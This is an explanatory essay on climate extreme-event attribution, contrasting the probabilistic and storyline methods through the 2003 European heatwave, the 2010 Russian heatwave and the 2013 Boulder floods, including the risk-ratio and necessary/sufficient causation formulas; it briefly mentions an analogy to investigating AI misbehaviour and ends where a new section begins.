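# Storyline and probabilistic attribution of extreme weather, and what each can show about AI misbehaviour

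## The two questions asked about an extreme event

Extreme event attribution is the branch of climate science that estimates how much human-caused climate change influenced a particular heatwave, flood, storm or drought. The field dates from 2003 and 2004. Attribution studies are now routine, and researchers can often finish one within days of a disaster (Andrew Dessler, *Missing the boat on extreme event attribution*, 2026).

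Researchers study how warming affects extreme weather in two main ways. In the probabilistic approach, also called risk-based or unconditional attribution, they estimate how warming changed the frequency of events of a given kind. In the storyline approach, or conditional attribution, they take the observed weather pattern as given and estimate how warming changed that one event, such as how much hotter it made a heatwave or how much heavier it made the rain. The two approaches can give seemingly contradictory answers about the same event, and climate scientists have argued over which to prefer. Anyone investigating misbehaviour by an AI system has a similar choice between asking what produced the behaviour in one case and asking how often it occurs across many.

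### Why "did climate change cause this?" has no single answer

*Human Contribution to the European Heatwave of 2003* (Stott, Stone and Allen, 2004) called it an "ill-posed question" whether human influence caused that heatwave in a simple deterministic sense, because almost any such event might have occurred by chance in an unmodified climate. *A Common Framework for Approaches to Extreme Event Attribution* (Shepherd, 2016) adds that even in today's climate, a truly extreme event requires unusual weather, so climate change can be at most a contributing factor.

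A small contribution can still matter a great deal, because damage often rises out of proportion to the hazard. When water has reached the top of a flood wall, for example, one more centimetre may flood the land behind it.

In *How do scientists know if climate change made a heat wave*, Smiley, Singh and colleagues say that attribution scientists ask how an extreme event would have differed in a world without the added greenhouse gases, and how warming changed the chances of its occurring, rather than whether climate change caused it. The four were members of the committee that reviewed the field for the US National Academies in 2026. Both questions need a counterfactual, the world as it would have been without the cause under study. Because nobody can observe that world, researchers either simulate it with a climate model or use the early decades of the weather record in its place. The second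 method assumes that all the change since then is human-made.

### Counting events with and without warming

In January 2003 the Thames was flooding, and the water was about 30 centimetres from the kitchen door of Myles Allen, a climate scientist in Oxford. A Met Office representative had just said on the radio that nobody could attribute this particular flood to past emissions. *Q&A* (Tandon, 2024) recounts that Allen wondered whether this was impossible in principle or only for the time being. His resulting commentary, *Liability for climate change* (Allen, 2003), led to the probabilistic approach. Allen then joined Peter Stott and Dáithí Stone to study that summer's European heatwave, in the first formal attribution study of a single event.

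Researchers doing probabilistic attribution first choose an event class, which is the set of events they will count as similar to the observed one. They need a class because a single summer has no frequency. The class usually includes everything beyond a threshold in a given region and season. Stott and colleagues chose summers in which the average temperature over a large part of Europe and the Mediterranean exceeded the 1961–1990 mean by more than 1.6 °C. Only 2003 had passed that threshold since the record began in 1851. They then used a climate model to compare the actual climate with one shaped only by natural influences, such as the sun and volcanoes.

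The comparison yields two probabilities. Call the probability of the event class with human influence p1, and its probability without that influence p0. Two measures follow:

risk ratio = p1 / p0

fraction of attributable risk (FAR) = 1 − p0 / p1

Suppose that summers beyond some threshold came once in 100 years without warming and now come once in 25. Then p0 is 0.01 and p1 is 0.04. The risk ratio is 4, and the FAR is 1 − 0.01/0.04, or 0.75. A century of today's climate would have four such summers on average, three more than without warming. Each measure can be calculated from the other, since the FAR equals 1 minus the inverse of the risk ratio. A risk ratio of 2 gives a FAR of 0.5, and a risk ratio of 10 gives a FAR of 0.9.

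The figures in this example match the best estimate for 2003. The UN's climate science panel, the IPCC (2007), reports a mean FAR of 0.75 from the study, which is a fourfold increase in risk. *Attribution of singular weather events to climate change*, in the Encyclopedia of the Environment, gives a wide range for the risk ratio, from 2 to 10. Stott and colleagues therefore concluded more cautiously, with more than 90% confidence, that human influence had at least doubled the risk.

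A FAR of 0.75 means that warming made the event four times as likely, not that it supplied three quarters of the heat. If summer temperatures follow a bell curve, shifting the curve up by a little under 0.6 standard deviations is enough to turn a 1-in-100 summer into a 1-in-25 one. A high FAR also does not mean that warming alone is enough to cause such a summer. Shepherd points out that even when the FAR is close to 1, the event may still need rare weather, and may not recur while the warming persists.

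The risk ratio can also change considerably with the region, averaging period or threshold used to define the event class, and there is seldom one obviously correct choice. The US National Academies, in their 2016 assessment of the field, accepted that once researchers move from the event to a class, their answers "are no longer directly about the actual event". Stott and colleagues left the summer of 2003 out of their analysis to avoid the bias that comes from picking a case because it was extreme. An answer about the class is more useful to someone deciding how many hospital beds a city needs in future summers than to someone who wants to know what happened in 2003.

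### Heat, moisture and circulation

The reliability of an estimate of p1 and p0 depends largely on which part of the climate system produced the event. Climate scientists separate the circulation, the large-scale pattern of winds and pressure that determines where it is hot, dry or wet, from the heat and moisture it moves. Dynamic changes are changes in the circulation, and thermodynamic changes are changes in heat or moisture, such as a warmer sea or more water vapour in the air.

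The most useful thermodynamic rule in this field is the Clausius–Clapeyron relation, which gives the rate at which the air's capacity for water vapour grows with temperature:

(1/e) × de/dT = L / (R × T²)

Here e is the vapour pressure at which air is saturated, T the temperature in kelvin, L the heat needed to evaporate a kilogram of water, and R the gas constant for water vapour. The right-hand side is about 7% per degree Celsius at 5 °C and about 6% at 27 °C. The growth compounds, so at 7% per degree, two degrees of warming raise e by about 14%.

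This describes how much water vapour the air can hold, and the air does not always hold that much. Trenberth, Fasullo and Shepherd (2015), in *Attribution of climate extreme events*, report that moisture over the oceans has risen at about the expected rate, but that over land, especially in summer, there may not be enough water to evaporate. Warmer air gives a storm more vapour to turn into rain where the ground is wet or the sea is near, and draws more moisture out of the soil in a drought.

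Models agree on these changes because they follow from well-understood physics and from warming that every model reproduces. They disagree about changes in circulation. Differences in energy drive the winds, so a warmer atmosphere with more energy is not necessarily stormier. The Arctic is warming faster than the tropics, which tends to reduce the contrast between them near the surface. According to Shepherd, models disagree because the changes they simulate are small compared with natural variability, scientists understand the mechanisms poorly, and the results are sensitive to processes too small for the models to resolve, which modellers represent with approximate formulas. Trenberth and colleagues note that a large shift in the winds can appear in one run of a model and look quite different in the next.

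Most models project drying around the Mediterranean in the winter half of the year, for example, but by very different amounts. Shepherd reports that differences in how the winds over North Africa respond to warming explain about 80% of the variance between models. Observations have not resolved this disagreement. Thompson, Ermis and Athanase (2026), in *The need for multi-method extreme event attribution*, write that circulation changes are beginning to emerge in the records and often lie outside the models' range.

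A probabilistic study of a heatwave is therefore fairly reliable. A study of a storm has to estimate, among other things, whether warming made that kind of storm pattern more or less common, and once researchers allow for the uncertainty in that estimate, they are likely to report "no effect detected". The National Academies' *The Science of Extreme Event Attribution* (2026) similarly places the highest confidence in results for extreme heat and cold and for other events that warming strongly influences, such as large-scale heavy rain, and the lowest where records are short or small-scale air motions matter most, as in thunderstorms and tornadoes.

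### Holding the weather fixed

Trenberth and colleagues proposed the storyline approach in 2015 to get round this difficulty, drawing partly on the 2013 floods in Boulder, Colorado. They suggested taking the atmospheric circulation as given and asking how known changes in heat, moisture and sea level altered the event's effects. For a flood, that means asking where the moisture came from and whether a warmer ocean added to it, and for a drought, how much the extra heat dried the soil. Holding some feature of the event fixed while varying the cause is called conditioning, and methods differ in how much they fix.

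Shepherd compares this with accident investigation. An investigator of a car crash usually finds several contributing factors, such as a wet road, a worn tyre and a late reaction, and asks how much difference each made with the others in place. The investigator doesn't need to know how often cars crash there. Shepherd's example from climate science is a study by Martin Hoerling and colleagues of the 2011 Texas drought and heatwave. They found that natural variability was the dominant cause, mainly through a lack of rain associated with unusual temperatures in the Pacific. But they attributed about 0.7 °C of the heat, roughly 20% of its excess over the 1981–2010 average, to human-caused warming.

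What the approach leaves out is any change in how often the weather pattern itself occurs. Shepherd makes this precise with some elementary probability. Let E be the extreme event and D the weather pattern, and suppose that E cannot happen without D. Then

P(E) = P(D) × P(E given D)

and dividing the value with warming by the value without it splits the risk ratio into two factors:

risk ratio = (change in the frequency of D) × (conditional risk ratio)

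The conditional risk ratio compares only cases that share the same circulation. Suppose warming doubles the chance of a flood when a certain storm pattern occurs, but makes the pattern half as common. The conditional risk ratio is 2 and the full risk ratio is 1. One team could correctly report that warming made such a storm twice as likely to cause a flood, and another could correctly report that such floods are no more frequent than before.

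Shepherd argues that the first factor is so uncertain that it is best to assume it doesn't change, unless there are strong grounds for assuming something else. This keeps the uncertainty in that factor from obscuring a quantity that is known fairly well. But it is still an assumption, and how reasonable it is depends on the event.

### Errors and current practice

A study makes a false negative, or type II error, when it misses an influence that exists, and a false positive, or type I error, when it finds one that doesn't. Overstating the size of a real influence is a separate mistake. If warming added 5% to a storm's rainfall and a study puts the figure at 50%, the study correctly detects an influence but greatly overestimates its size.

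Nicholas Leach, an Oxford researcher who has used the storyline approach in several studies, told Tandon that probabilistic attribution often produces false negatives because the models' noisy circulation hides the signal of climate change. Other researchers have criticised storyline studies for producing false positives. There is also a dispute, partly about values, over which error does more harm.

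Both approaches are in use in 2026. In February Carbon Brief reported on its *Attribution* page that climate change had made "fire weather" in Chile and Argentina three times more likely, which corresponds to a FAR of about two thirds. In October, after Storm Adam flooded parts of Spain, France and Italy, Alberti, Faranda and colleagues (2026) from the rapid-analysis project ClimaMeter conditioned on the circulation instead. In *2026/10/19-20 Storm Adam*, they compared past days with a similar weather pattern and found that those since 1988 brought about 7% more rain than those between 1950 and 1987. The increase was statistically significant over south-eastern France but not over eastern Spain, where 632 mm of rain fell on the town of Pego in 36 hours. Rainfall there might not have changed, or the analysis might have missed a change because its resolution of about 50 km smooths out such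 local extremes.

Many researchers now call the two approaches complementary, among them Shepherd, Smiley and colleagues, and Thompson and colleagues. Several told Tandon that the early tension between the two camps has eased and that many scientists publish with both methods. The National Academies committee wants more studies that apply several approaches to the same event. But *Multi-method extreme event attribution* (Ermis, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) found that where the climate signal is uncertain, the choice of method can change the sign of the result.

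## The size and the frequency of the 2010 Russian heatwave

In July 2010 an area of high pressure settled over western Russia and stayed there for weeks. Meteorologists call a stationary high like this a block because it diverts the winds that would otherwise change the weather. The region had its warmest July since at least 1880, about 5 °C above average, and the heat lasted until the third week of August. About 55,000 people died, crop production fell by a quarter, and losses exceeded $15 billion. Within two years climate scientists had published two apparently opposite accounts of the role of global warming, and a third paper arguing that the two did not conflict.

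### Two opposite conclusions

In *Was there a basis for anticipating the 2010 Russian heat wave?*, Dole, Hoerling and colleagues (2011) looked for a warming trend in July temperatures from 1880 to 2009, averaged over a large area roughly centred on Moscow. They found none, as the linear trend over those 130 years was −0.1 °C. July was neither significantly warmer nor significantly more variable after 1945 than before.

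In 22 climate models driven by rising greenhouse gases, hot extremes in the region showed no clear trend up to 2009. The researchers ran two atmospheric models, each 50 times with the sea temperatures, sea ice and carbon dioxide of July 2010 and 50 times with average conditions for 1971–2000. On average, the 2010 conditions produced only a weak response that did not resemble the observed block. But individual runs produced a block and heat much like the real ones, so the atmosphere could generate such an event by chance.

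Dole and colleagues concluded that the heatwave was mainly natural, and that human-caused warming was very unlikely to have contributed substantially to its magnitude. They noted that fifty runs were too few to measure changes in the odds of rare extremes. They judged from the 22 climate models that the region might be about to enter a period in which such heatwaves rapidly become more likely.

Rahmstorf and Coumou (2011), in *Increase of Extreme Events in a Warming World*, asked how many new July heat records to expect in Moscow, given how much the city had warmed. They fitted a smooth curve to the temperature series since 1880 to represent the slowly changing climate, and treated the variation around it as random noise. They left 2010 out of the fit so that the extreme month would not exaggerate the trend. Then they generated 100,000 artificial series by adding new random noise to the curve,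 and counted the records.

For the decade 2000–2009 they expected 0.41 records with the trend and 0.079 in a stationary climate, according to PIK's *The Moscow heat wave of summer 2010*, a page that their institute in Potsdam published alongside the paper. The trend had therefore multiplied the expected number by about five, and

(0.41 − 0.079) / 0.41 ≈ 0.81

Rahmstorf and Coumou (2011) estimated a probability of about 80% that the 2010 record would not have occurred without climate warming. "Climate warming" here means the local warming trend, whatever its cause. They relied on other studies to attribute that trend to greenhouse gases.

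Part of the disagreement was over whether western Russia had warmed in July. In a blog post, *The Moscow Warming Hole* (2011), Rahmstorf and Coumou pointed out that the other team had used data adjusted for the extra heat of cities. The adjustment reduced Moscow's warming since 1880 by 1.8 °C in every month, although the city's extra heat occurs mostly in winter. In their view, this turned a strong July warming into a slight cooling. Fitting a straight line from 1880 also hid the recent rise around Moscow, which was 1.4 °C between 1979 and 2009 in satellite data.

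NOAA, the US agency where Dole and Hoerling worked, replied with a draft assessment, *Ongoing Scientific Assessment of the 2010 Western Russia Heatwave* (2011). Its scientists agreed that every data set showed warming since 1979, by between 0.20 and 0.49 °C per decade. But the region had warmed appreciably less than the Moscow station, and 30-year rises of similar size had occurred there early in the twentieth century. They thought a greenhouse signal probably existed but was too small relative to natural swings to detect with high confidence. In an earlier press release from CIRES, a research institute in Colorado, Dole had compared detecting the signal to hearing a quiet conversation under the roar of a fan. The NOAA scientists also accepted that warming would have raised the chance of crossing a given temperature, though the size of the increase depends heavily on how much background warming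 one assumes.

### How a fifth of the heat can go with a tripled frequency

Otto, Massey and colleagues argued in *Reconciling two approaches to attribution of the 2010 Russian heat wave* (2012) that the two teams' findings did not substantively contradict each other. One team had explained the heatwave's magnitude and the other its frequency. An event's magnitude can be mostly natural even when warming accounts for most of its present probability.

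They began with observations since 1950, in which July temperatures in the region had risen about 1.9 times as fast as the global average. A July as hot as the one in 2010 would occur about once in 1,000 years in a climate without that trend, and about once in 250 years with it.

They then used a climate model that volunteers ran on their home computers, which gave them about 1,600 simulations for the 1960s and 1,200 for the 2000s. A heatwave as large as the one in 2010 occurred once every 99 years in the 1960s simulations and once every 33 years in the 2000s simulations. A once-in-33-years heatwave was also about 1 °C hotter in the 2000s simulations than in the 1960s ones, which is a fifth of the 5 °C anomaly in 2010.

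Otto and colleagues called these results illustrative only. The model ran 3 °C too hot, and they had to correct its average and variability before counting events. They also compared two decades, rather than a climate with human influence and one without. In the present climate, the event occurs once in 33 years according to the model and once in 250 according to the observations, although the risk ratios are similar, at 3 and 4. The fivefold increase that Rahmstorf and Coumou found is in a different quantity. They counted any new record in Moscow, however small the margin, whereas Otto and colleagues counted Julys at least as hot as that of 2010 over the whole region.

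An invented example shows the arithmetic without these complications. Suppose that summer temperatures in some region follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1.5 °C, that warming adds 1 °C to every summer, and that one summer stands 5 °C above the old mean. Warming has supplied 1 °C of the 5, or a fifth of the anomaly. To reach that level without warming, the weather has to supply all 5 °C, which is 3.33 standard deviations. With warming it has to supply only 4 °C, or 2.67 standard deviations. The probabilities are

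p0 ≈ 0.00043 and p1 ≈ 0.0038

so the risk ratio is about 9 and the FAR about 0.89. A summer that used to come once in about 2,300 years now comes once in about 260.

The risk ratio is so large because the probability in a bell curve falls quickly towards its edges. Summers that would be at least 4 °C above the old mean without warming are nine times as common as summers that would be at least 5 °C above it, and 1 °C of warming brings all of them to at least 5 °C. For a milder event, warming accounts for a larger share of the anomaly, but the risk ratio is smaller. If the summer had been only 2 °C above the old mean, warming would have accounted for half of the anomaly, and the risk ratio would have been only about 2.8.

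Unlike the share of the anomaly due to warming, the risk ratio also depends on how much summer temperatures vary from year to year. If the standard deviation is 2 °C instead of 1.5 °C, warming still supplies a fifth of the 5 °C anomaly, but the risk ratio falls from about 9 to about 3.7, so the share alone is not enough to calculate the ratio.

Both measures depend on the local warming. If Julys in western Russia had not warmed, as the trend since 1880 in the adjusted data suggested, this simple shift would have added nothing to the magnitude and left the frequency unchanged. The reconciliation works if there was roughly 1 °C of warming, but it does not settle the factual disagreement over the temperature data.

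### Necessary and sufficient causes

Hannart, Pearl and colleagues (2015), in *Causal counterfactual theory for the attribution of weather and climate-related events*, traced some of the confusion in the field to the lack of a definition of "cause". They borrowed two from the general theory of causation, which Judea Pearl, a computer scientist, had done much to develop. A necessary cause is one without which the event would not have happened, though other things may also have been required. A sufficient cause is one that always brings the event about, though the event may also happen without it. Each has a probability:

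- The probability of necessary causation (PN) is the chance that the event would not have occurred without the cause, given that both did occur.
- The probability of sufficient causation (PS) is the chance that the event would have occurred with the cause, given that neither did occur.

To calculate these probabilities from p1 and p0, Hannart and colleagues make two assumptions. The first, exogeneity, holds if the cause is set from outside the system, as greenhouse gases are when a modeller prescribes them. Then any difference between the two sets of simulations is an effect of the cause. The other is monotonicity: warming never prevents an event that would have occurred without it. Under these assumptions

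PN = 1 − p0 / p1

PS = 1 − (1 − p1) / (1 − p0)

PN has the same formula as the FAR, so PN is about 0.89 in the invented example. PS is about 0.003 in that example.

Out of 100,000 summers, about 43 reach the 5 °C mark without warming and about 383 reach it with warming. By monotonicity, the 383 include all 43, so the other 340 reach it only because of the warming. The probability of necessity is therefore 340/383, or 0.89. Of the 99,957 summers that fall short without warming, adding it lifts the same 340 over the mark, so the probability of sufficiency is 340/99,957, or about 0.003. Warming is close to necessary because few summers reach 5 °C without it, but it is far from sufficient because it adds only 1 °C and the weather very rarely supplies the other 4 °C.

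The balance changes with the event class. The table uses the same invented climate.

| Summer at least this warm, relative to the old mean | p0 | p1 | Risk ratio | PN | PS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 °C | 0.91 | 0.98 | 1.1 | 0.07 | 0.75 |
| 0 °C | 0.50 | 0.75 | 1.5 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| +3 °C | 0.023 | 0.091 | 4.0 | 0.75 | 0.07 |
| +5 °C | 0.00043 | 0.0038 | 8.9 | 0.89 | 0.003 |

Warming is often enough to prevent an unusually cold summer, though seldom necessary, whereas extreme heat often requires warming but seldom follows from it alone. Hannart and colleagues found the same pattern when they reanalysed the 2003 European heatwave. For illustration, they chose return periods of 1,250 years without human emissions and 125 years with them, from wide ranges. These gave a probability of 0.9 that emissions were necessary for the event (PN) and 0.0072 that they were sufficient (PS). When they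 redefined the event as at least one such summer in 200 years, both probabilities came to about 0.8. That calculation assumes a constant climate over the 200 years, which they acknowledge is unrealistic and makes PS in particular too high.

Monotonicity is the more debatable of the two assumptions. Hannart and colleagues think that exceptions are physically implausible for a broad class of events. In the invented example it holds because every summer gains 1 °C. But the real 2010 heatwave needed a block, and Dole and colleagues cited high-resolution simulations in which blocks over Europe and the Atlantic become less frequent late this century. If warming sometimes stops a block from forming, it prevents some heatwaves that would otherwise have happened, and the two formulas then give only lower bounds for PN and PS.

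### Replaying the summer of 2010

A storyline study takes the block as given, so it doesn't have to estimate how often blocks form. van Garderen, Feser and Shepherd (2021), in *A methodology for attributing the role of climate change in extreme events*, simulated the summer of 2010 in a global model whose large-scale winds they kept close to the observed ones. They ran it three times with the actual sea temperatures and greenhouse gases and three times with cooler seas and 1890 greenhouse gas levels, and the block appeared in both versions.

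The region's mean temperature peaked in early August at about 10 °C above the 1985–2015 average for the time of year. Van Garderen and colleagues attributed about 2 °C of this to human-caused warming and the other 8 °C to natural variability. South of Moscow, the human contribution reached 4 °C in the first half of August. They concluded that the heatwave would have been unprecedented even without climate change. The soil dried out to a similar degree with and without climate change, so the drought that intensified the heat would have occurred anyway.

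The human contribution was about three times the model's global warming of 0.66 °C, and it was largest when and where the heat was worst. In the same kind of simulation of the 2003 heatwave, warming added a steady 0.6 °C or so across Europe all summer. The researchers suggest that the Russian block cut the region off from the moderating influence of the sea, so that the direct effect of greenhouse gases showed more strongly, but they say this needs further analysis. The invented example's assumption that warming adds the same 1 °C to every summer is therefore too simple for Russia, where warming seems to have added more to the hottest weeks than to ordinary ones.

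The 2 °C is a fifth of the 10 °C, the same share as in the earlier reconciliation, but the agreement is partly a coincidence. Otto and colleagues compared monthly averages in the 1960s and the 2000s, while the storyline figure is the difference between the actual climate and a pre-industrial one at the peak of the heatwave. The 10 °C is also measured from an average that already includes some of the warming. The simulations cannot show whether such a summer has become more frequent, because there were only three runs of each kind and the winds were fixed.

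### Choosing between the answers

Climate change can have contributed a fifth of the heat in July 2010 and also tripled the frequency of such heat, but this does not settle which figure to use. In a later commentary, *The attribution question*, Otto, van Oldenborgh and colleagues cite the Russian studies as an example of complementary results but firmly favour using frequency. They argue that people who ask whether climate change is to blame, or how to rebuild, care about the harm, and so need to know whether events at least as harmful have become more likely.

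Hannart and colleagues recommend different probabilities for different users. A court assigning responsibility for a past event needs PN, the probability that the cause was necessary. Suppose someone fires a gun in an apparently deserted place and hits a person a kilometre away. The shot was very unlikely to hurt anyone, so PS, the probability that the cause was sufficient, is close to zero. The shooter is still responsible, because the injury would not have happened without the shot. A planner needs PS to assess the harm from continued emissions and PN to assess the benefit of cutting them.

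On this view, a high PN justifies saying that emissions caused a particular heatwave, in the sense that it would not have happened without them. Feser and Shepherd (2025), in *The concept of spectrally nudged storylines for extreme event attribution*, are more cautious about what a frequency can establish. They distinguish general causation, the potential to cause a kind of event, from specific causation, the actual cause of one event. They argue that probabilistic studies show general causation, and that conclusions about a population do not reliably apply to individual members.

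Suppose that a crop fails whenever the summer is at least 3 °C above the old mean. From the table, PN for such summers is 0.75, which would meet the civil courts' standard of more than one half. But in the invented summer, weather alone accounted for 4 °C, so the crop would have failed without any warming. If the crop instead failed only at 4.5 °C or more, warming would have made the difference. PN is a sound estimate for someone who knows only that the summer reached the threshold, but the share of the magnitude is more useful to someone who also knows how much of the heat came from the weather.

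## Opposite answers about the 2013 Boulder floods

Climate scientists disagreed about the direction of warming's effect on the September 2013 floods in Colorado, whereas the two teams that studied the Russian heatwave had disagreed about how much warming contributed. Martin Hoerling and colleagues calculated that warming had probably made such heavy September rain less likely in the region. Trenberth, Fasullo and Shepherd replied that warming had made the flooding worse, and used the case to argue for the storyline approach.

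### A week of rain on the Front Range

Boulder lies at the foot of the Front Range, where the Rocky Mountains rise from the plains of eastern Colorado. Rain began there on 9 September 2013 and became torrential two days later. Boulder received 231 mm on 12 September, almost twice its previous daily record, and 436 mm over the week. Scientific American's *What Is the Climate Change Context behind the Colorado Floods?* (2013) reported that 2013 was already the city's wettest year on record, with three months left. At least nine people died, and the storm destroyed or damaged 900 homes, according to Berkeley Lab's *Hindcasting study investigates the extreme 2013 Colorado flood*. Later estimates put the property damage at almost $4 billion.

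An area of low pressure had stalled over the southwestern United States, with a blocking high to its north over the Canadian Rockies. The winds around them drew tropical moisture into Colorado and pushed it against the mountains, where the air had to rise and lost its water as rain. This pattern resembles the summer monsoon and is unusual in September, but in their talk *An extreme event of our own*, Wolter, Hoerling and colleagues compared it with a very similar one in early September 1938, which also brought several days of heavy rain. They listed five other storms since 1965 that had dropped at least 250 mm on parts of the Front Range in a week or less. The long-term weather stations missed most of these storms, so their records make such rain look rarer than it is.

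### A smaller chance of heavy September rain

The first attribution study of the floods, by Hoerling (who had also worked on the Russian heatwave), Klaus Wolter and others, appeared in the American Meteorological Society's *Explaining Extreme Events of 2013 From a Climate Perspective* (2014). Their event class was heavy five-day rainfall in September, averaged over northeast Colorado. They chose an area larger than the storm, partly to suit their model and partly to avoid the bias of drawing a boundary around the wettest places. This area averaged 84 mm of rain over the five wettest days, much less than Boulder itself received.

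Hoerling and colleagues used a NASA model of the atmosphere, GEOS-5, with grid cells about 100 km across. They ran 12 simulations of 1871 to 2013 with the observed sea temperatures, sea ice and greenhouse gases, and compared the Septembers of 1871–1900 with those of 1983–2012. Five-day rainfall totals large enough to rank in the top 5% became 12% less frequent, and those in the top 1% became 44% less frequent, a risk ratio of 0.56. The total needed to reach the top 1% fell from 49 mm to 45 mm. They concluded that climate change had made extreme rain of this kind neither more likely nor more intense.

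The decline is surprising, because the model's atmosphere over the region held about 6% more water vapour in the recent period. To understand it, the team compared the driest tenth of five-day periods in the simulations with the moistest tenth. In the driest tenth, no total exceeded 50 mm. In the moistest tenth, totals ranged from almost no rain to the heaviest in the simulations. Moist air was therefore necessary for extreme rain but far from sufficient. Wolter and colleagues estimated that moisture explains less than a quarter of the variation in rainfall. Some other change in the model must have outweighed the extra moisture. The team suggested a change in the circulation or the stability of the air, but did not investigate further.

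They acknowledged that a result from a single model needs confirmation. The 44% is also less certain than it may look. Each 30-year period supplied 10,800 overlapping five-day totals, so the top 1% consists of about 108, and one storm can account for several of these. The 49 mm threshold is also far below the 84 mm that fell in 2013, so the 44% describes much milder events than the flood. Wolter stressed in *Rising atmospheric moisture from global warming not to blame for 2013 Colorado flood* that the decline was regional and that the study covered only September. He wanted to repeat it for late spring, the region's wettest season.

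### The reply of Trenberth and colleagues

The news release had a blunter headline, "Climate change not to blame for 2013 Colorado floods", which the local newspaper put on its front page. Trenberth called the study "largely irrelevant" in an interview with Climate Central (2014). Hoerling replied that the model had accounted for the warm Pacific and the flow of moisture towards Colorado, and said he was perplexed that Trenberth did not know this.

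In their 2015 paper, Trenberth and colleagues thought Hoerling's team was probably right that the arrangement of weather systems was rare and that climate change had no discernible role in it. But they objected that the team had not examined where the moisture came from.

They traced the moisture to the Pacific west of Mexico. In August 2013 the sea there was over 30 °C, more than 1 °C above normal, which made it the warmest patch of ocean in the western hemisphere. Satellites measured 75 mm of water vapour above it, which is the depth of water the vapour in a vertical column would form if it all condensed. The unusual winds then carried this moisture north. On 12 and 13 September, Denver had its three highest September readings of column water vapour since 1956, the highest at 34 mm. That is a lot for a city 1,600 metres above sea level, because most of the atmosphere's moisture lies lower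 down.

Trenberth and colleagues argued that such warm water and moist air probably would not have occurred without climate change. They added that a modest increase in moisture can have a disproportionate effect on a flood because mountains concentrate the rain and valleys concentrate the runoff.

They also criticised the model. In their experience, a model needs a grid about four times as fine to realistically simulate a narrow stream of moisture like this one. The 12 simulations of September 2013 had produced neither the rain nor the moisture, and they thought nobody could realistically attribute an event with a model that cannot reproduce it.

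This last criticism is stronger against a storyline study than against a probabilistic one. Someone estimating how often heavy rain falls needs a model that produces the right number of storms over many years, and GEOS-5 matched the observed distribution of September rainfall quite well. In a dozen runs, even a perfect model would be unlikely to produce so rare a storm in one particular month. The coarse grid still matters for the frequency estimate, because a model that represents the delivery of moisture poorly can match past rainfall and yet respond wrongly to warming.

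### The general argument for fixing the weather

Trenberth and colleagues noted that the Boulder study was one of 22 in the same collection, more than two thirds of which dealt mainly with the circulation and generally found little or no human influence. None of the eight studies of heavy rain or snow had worked out where the water came from. They blamed the field's starting assumption of no effect, under which researchers must establish the human influence afresh for every event and false negatives are likely. Since the warming is beyond doubt, they wanted researchers to ask what role it played rather than whether it played any.

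Besides asking where a flood's moisture came from, as they did for Boulder, they suggested these questions, all of which take the weather pattern as given:

- For any event, how did climate change affect the temperature, the rain or snow, and the resulting damage?
- For a drought, did the extra drying raise the risk of wildfire and make the drought longer?
- For a heatwave, how much did dry ground, which cannot cool by evaporation, add to the extra heat from global warming?
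- For extreme snow, where did the moisture come from, and were the seas that supplied it unusually warm?
- For a storm, how did warm seas and extra moisture affect its rainfall, and did a higher sea level worsen the coastal flooding?

They wrote that to answer such questions properly, researchers must be able to simulate the event itself and then change the heat and moisture. Their best example was Hurricane Sandy, which flooded parts of New York in 2012. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts had re-run its forecasts from five days before landfall, replacing the actual sea temperatures off the US coast with average ones, which were 1 to 1.5 °C cooler. The storm's track hardly changed, but with the actual, warmer sea it was more intense, with winds 3.6 metres per second faster and 35% more rain.

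Climate change accounts for only part of that 35%, because the sea also warms and cools naturally. Trenberth and colleagues attributed between a third and a half of the extra warmth to human activity. If the rain increased in proportion to the warmth, human activity would account for roughly 12 to 18 of the 35 percentage points.

For Boulder, they showed that the air was exceptionally moist and explained how a warmer ocean could have made it so, but they did not simulate the same storm without the warming. Their only general figure was an increase of about 5% in atmospheric moisture, associated with the 0.6 °C rise in global sea temperatures since the 1950s. They argued that a storm magnifies this increase, but did not calculate by how much in Colorado.

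Their own data also complicate the claim about the sea. They noted that the water west of Mexico had been just as warm during the El Niño events of 1997–98, 2004–05 and 2009–10. (El Niño is a natural warming of the tropical Pacific that recurs every few years.) They thought 2013 was unique because this patch was the warmest in the hemisphere, so air converged there and brought moisture with it. But a uniform warming of the oceans would not change which patch is warmest. That depends on the pattern of sea temperatures, which Trenberth and colleagues saw as clearly due in part to natural variability. The paper makes a human contribution to the moisture plausible, but gives no reliable estimate of its size.

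### Simulating the storm without the warming

Pall, Patricola and colleagues (2017) ran the missing experiment in *Diagnosing conditional anthropogenic contributions to heavy Colorado rainfall in September 2013*. They used a regional weather model, which covers only part of the globe and so needs information about the weather at its edges. They fed it the observed conditions every six hours so that it reproduced that week's large-scale weather pattern. They ran it 101 times with small random differences. Then they removed an estimate of the human influence on temperature, moisture, winds and sea temperature, lowered greenhouse gases to pre-industrial levels, and ran it another 101 times.

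Over the same part of Colorado that Hoerling's team had studied, the week's average rainfall was 30% higher with the human influence than without it. The 95% confidence interval is plus or minus 9 percentage points, which accounts for random differences between runs but not for errors in the model. About 23% of the rain in the warmer simulations (0.30/1.30) would not have fallen without the human influence.

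The team also counted how many runs reached the observed total of 82 mm. The proportion was 54% with human influence and 27% without it, so that

conditional risk ratio = 0.54 / 0.27 = 2.0

This ratio changes with the threshold, so Pall and colleagues preferred to report an increase by a factor of at least 1.3, which held for thresholds from 65 to 100 mm. The proportions are high because every run begins with the weather that caused the flood, so they don't show how often Colorado can expect such a week.

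A 30% increase in rain is much larger than the Clausius–Clapeyron relation alone implies. The region was 1.3 °C warmer in the simulations with human influence, and at 7% per degree the air could hold about 9% more vapour. The actual amount of vapour rose by 15%, and rain by 30%. Pall and colleagues explain the difference partly by a feedback in which heat released as vapour condenses into rain strengthens the rising air and draws in more moisture. Rain from such local upward motion increased by 45%, and the steadier large-scale rain by 17%.

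Changes in the winds also explain part of the extra rain. In the simulations with human influence, more air flowed north from the Gulf of Mexico and the tropical Pacific. The experiment therefore does not hold the circulation completely fixed, and some of the 30% depends on another model's estimate of how warming altered the winds, a kind of estimate that Trenberth and colleagues distrust. Pall and colleagues considered the change in the large-scale pattern small, and attributed most of the extra rain to warming and the local feedback. They also warned that if an experiment ties the conditions too closely to the details of the real event, almost any alteration will weaken the storm, and researchers may wrongly attribute the difference to climate change.

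### Counting heavy rain in all seasons

Eden, Wolter and colleagues (2016) returned to the question of frequency in *Multi-method attribution analysis of extreme precipitation in Boulder, Colorado*. Wolter had worked on the first study, and the team also included Otto and van Oldenborgh, two leading advocates of the probabilistic approach.

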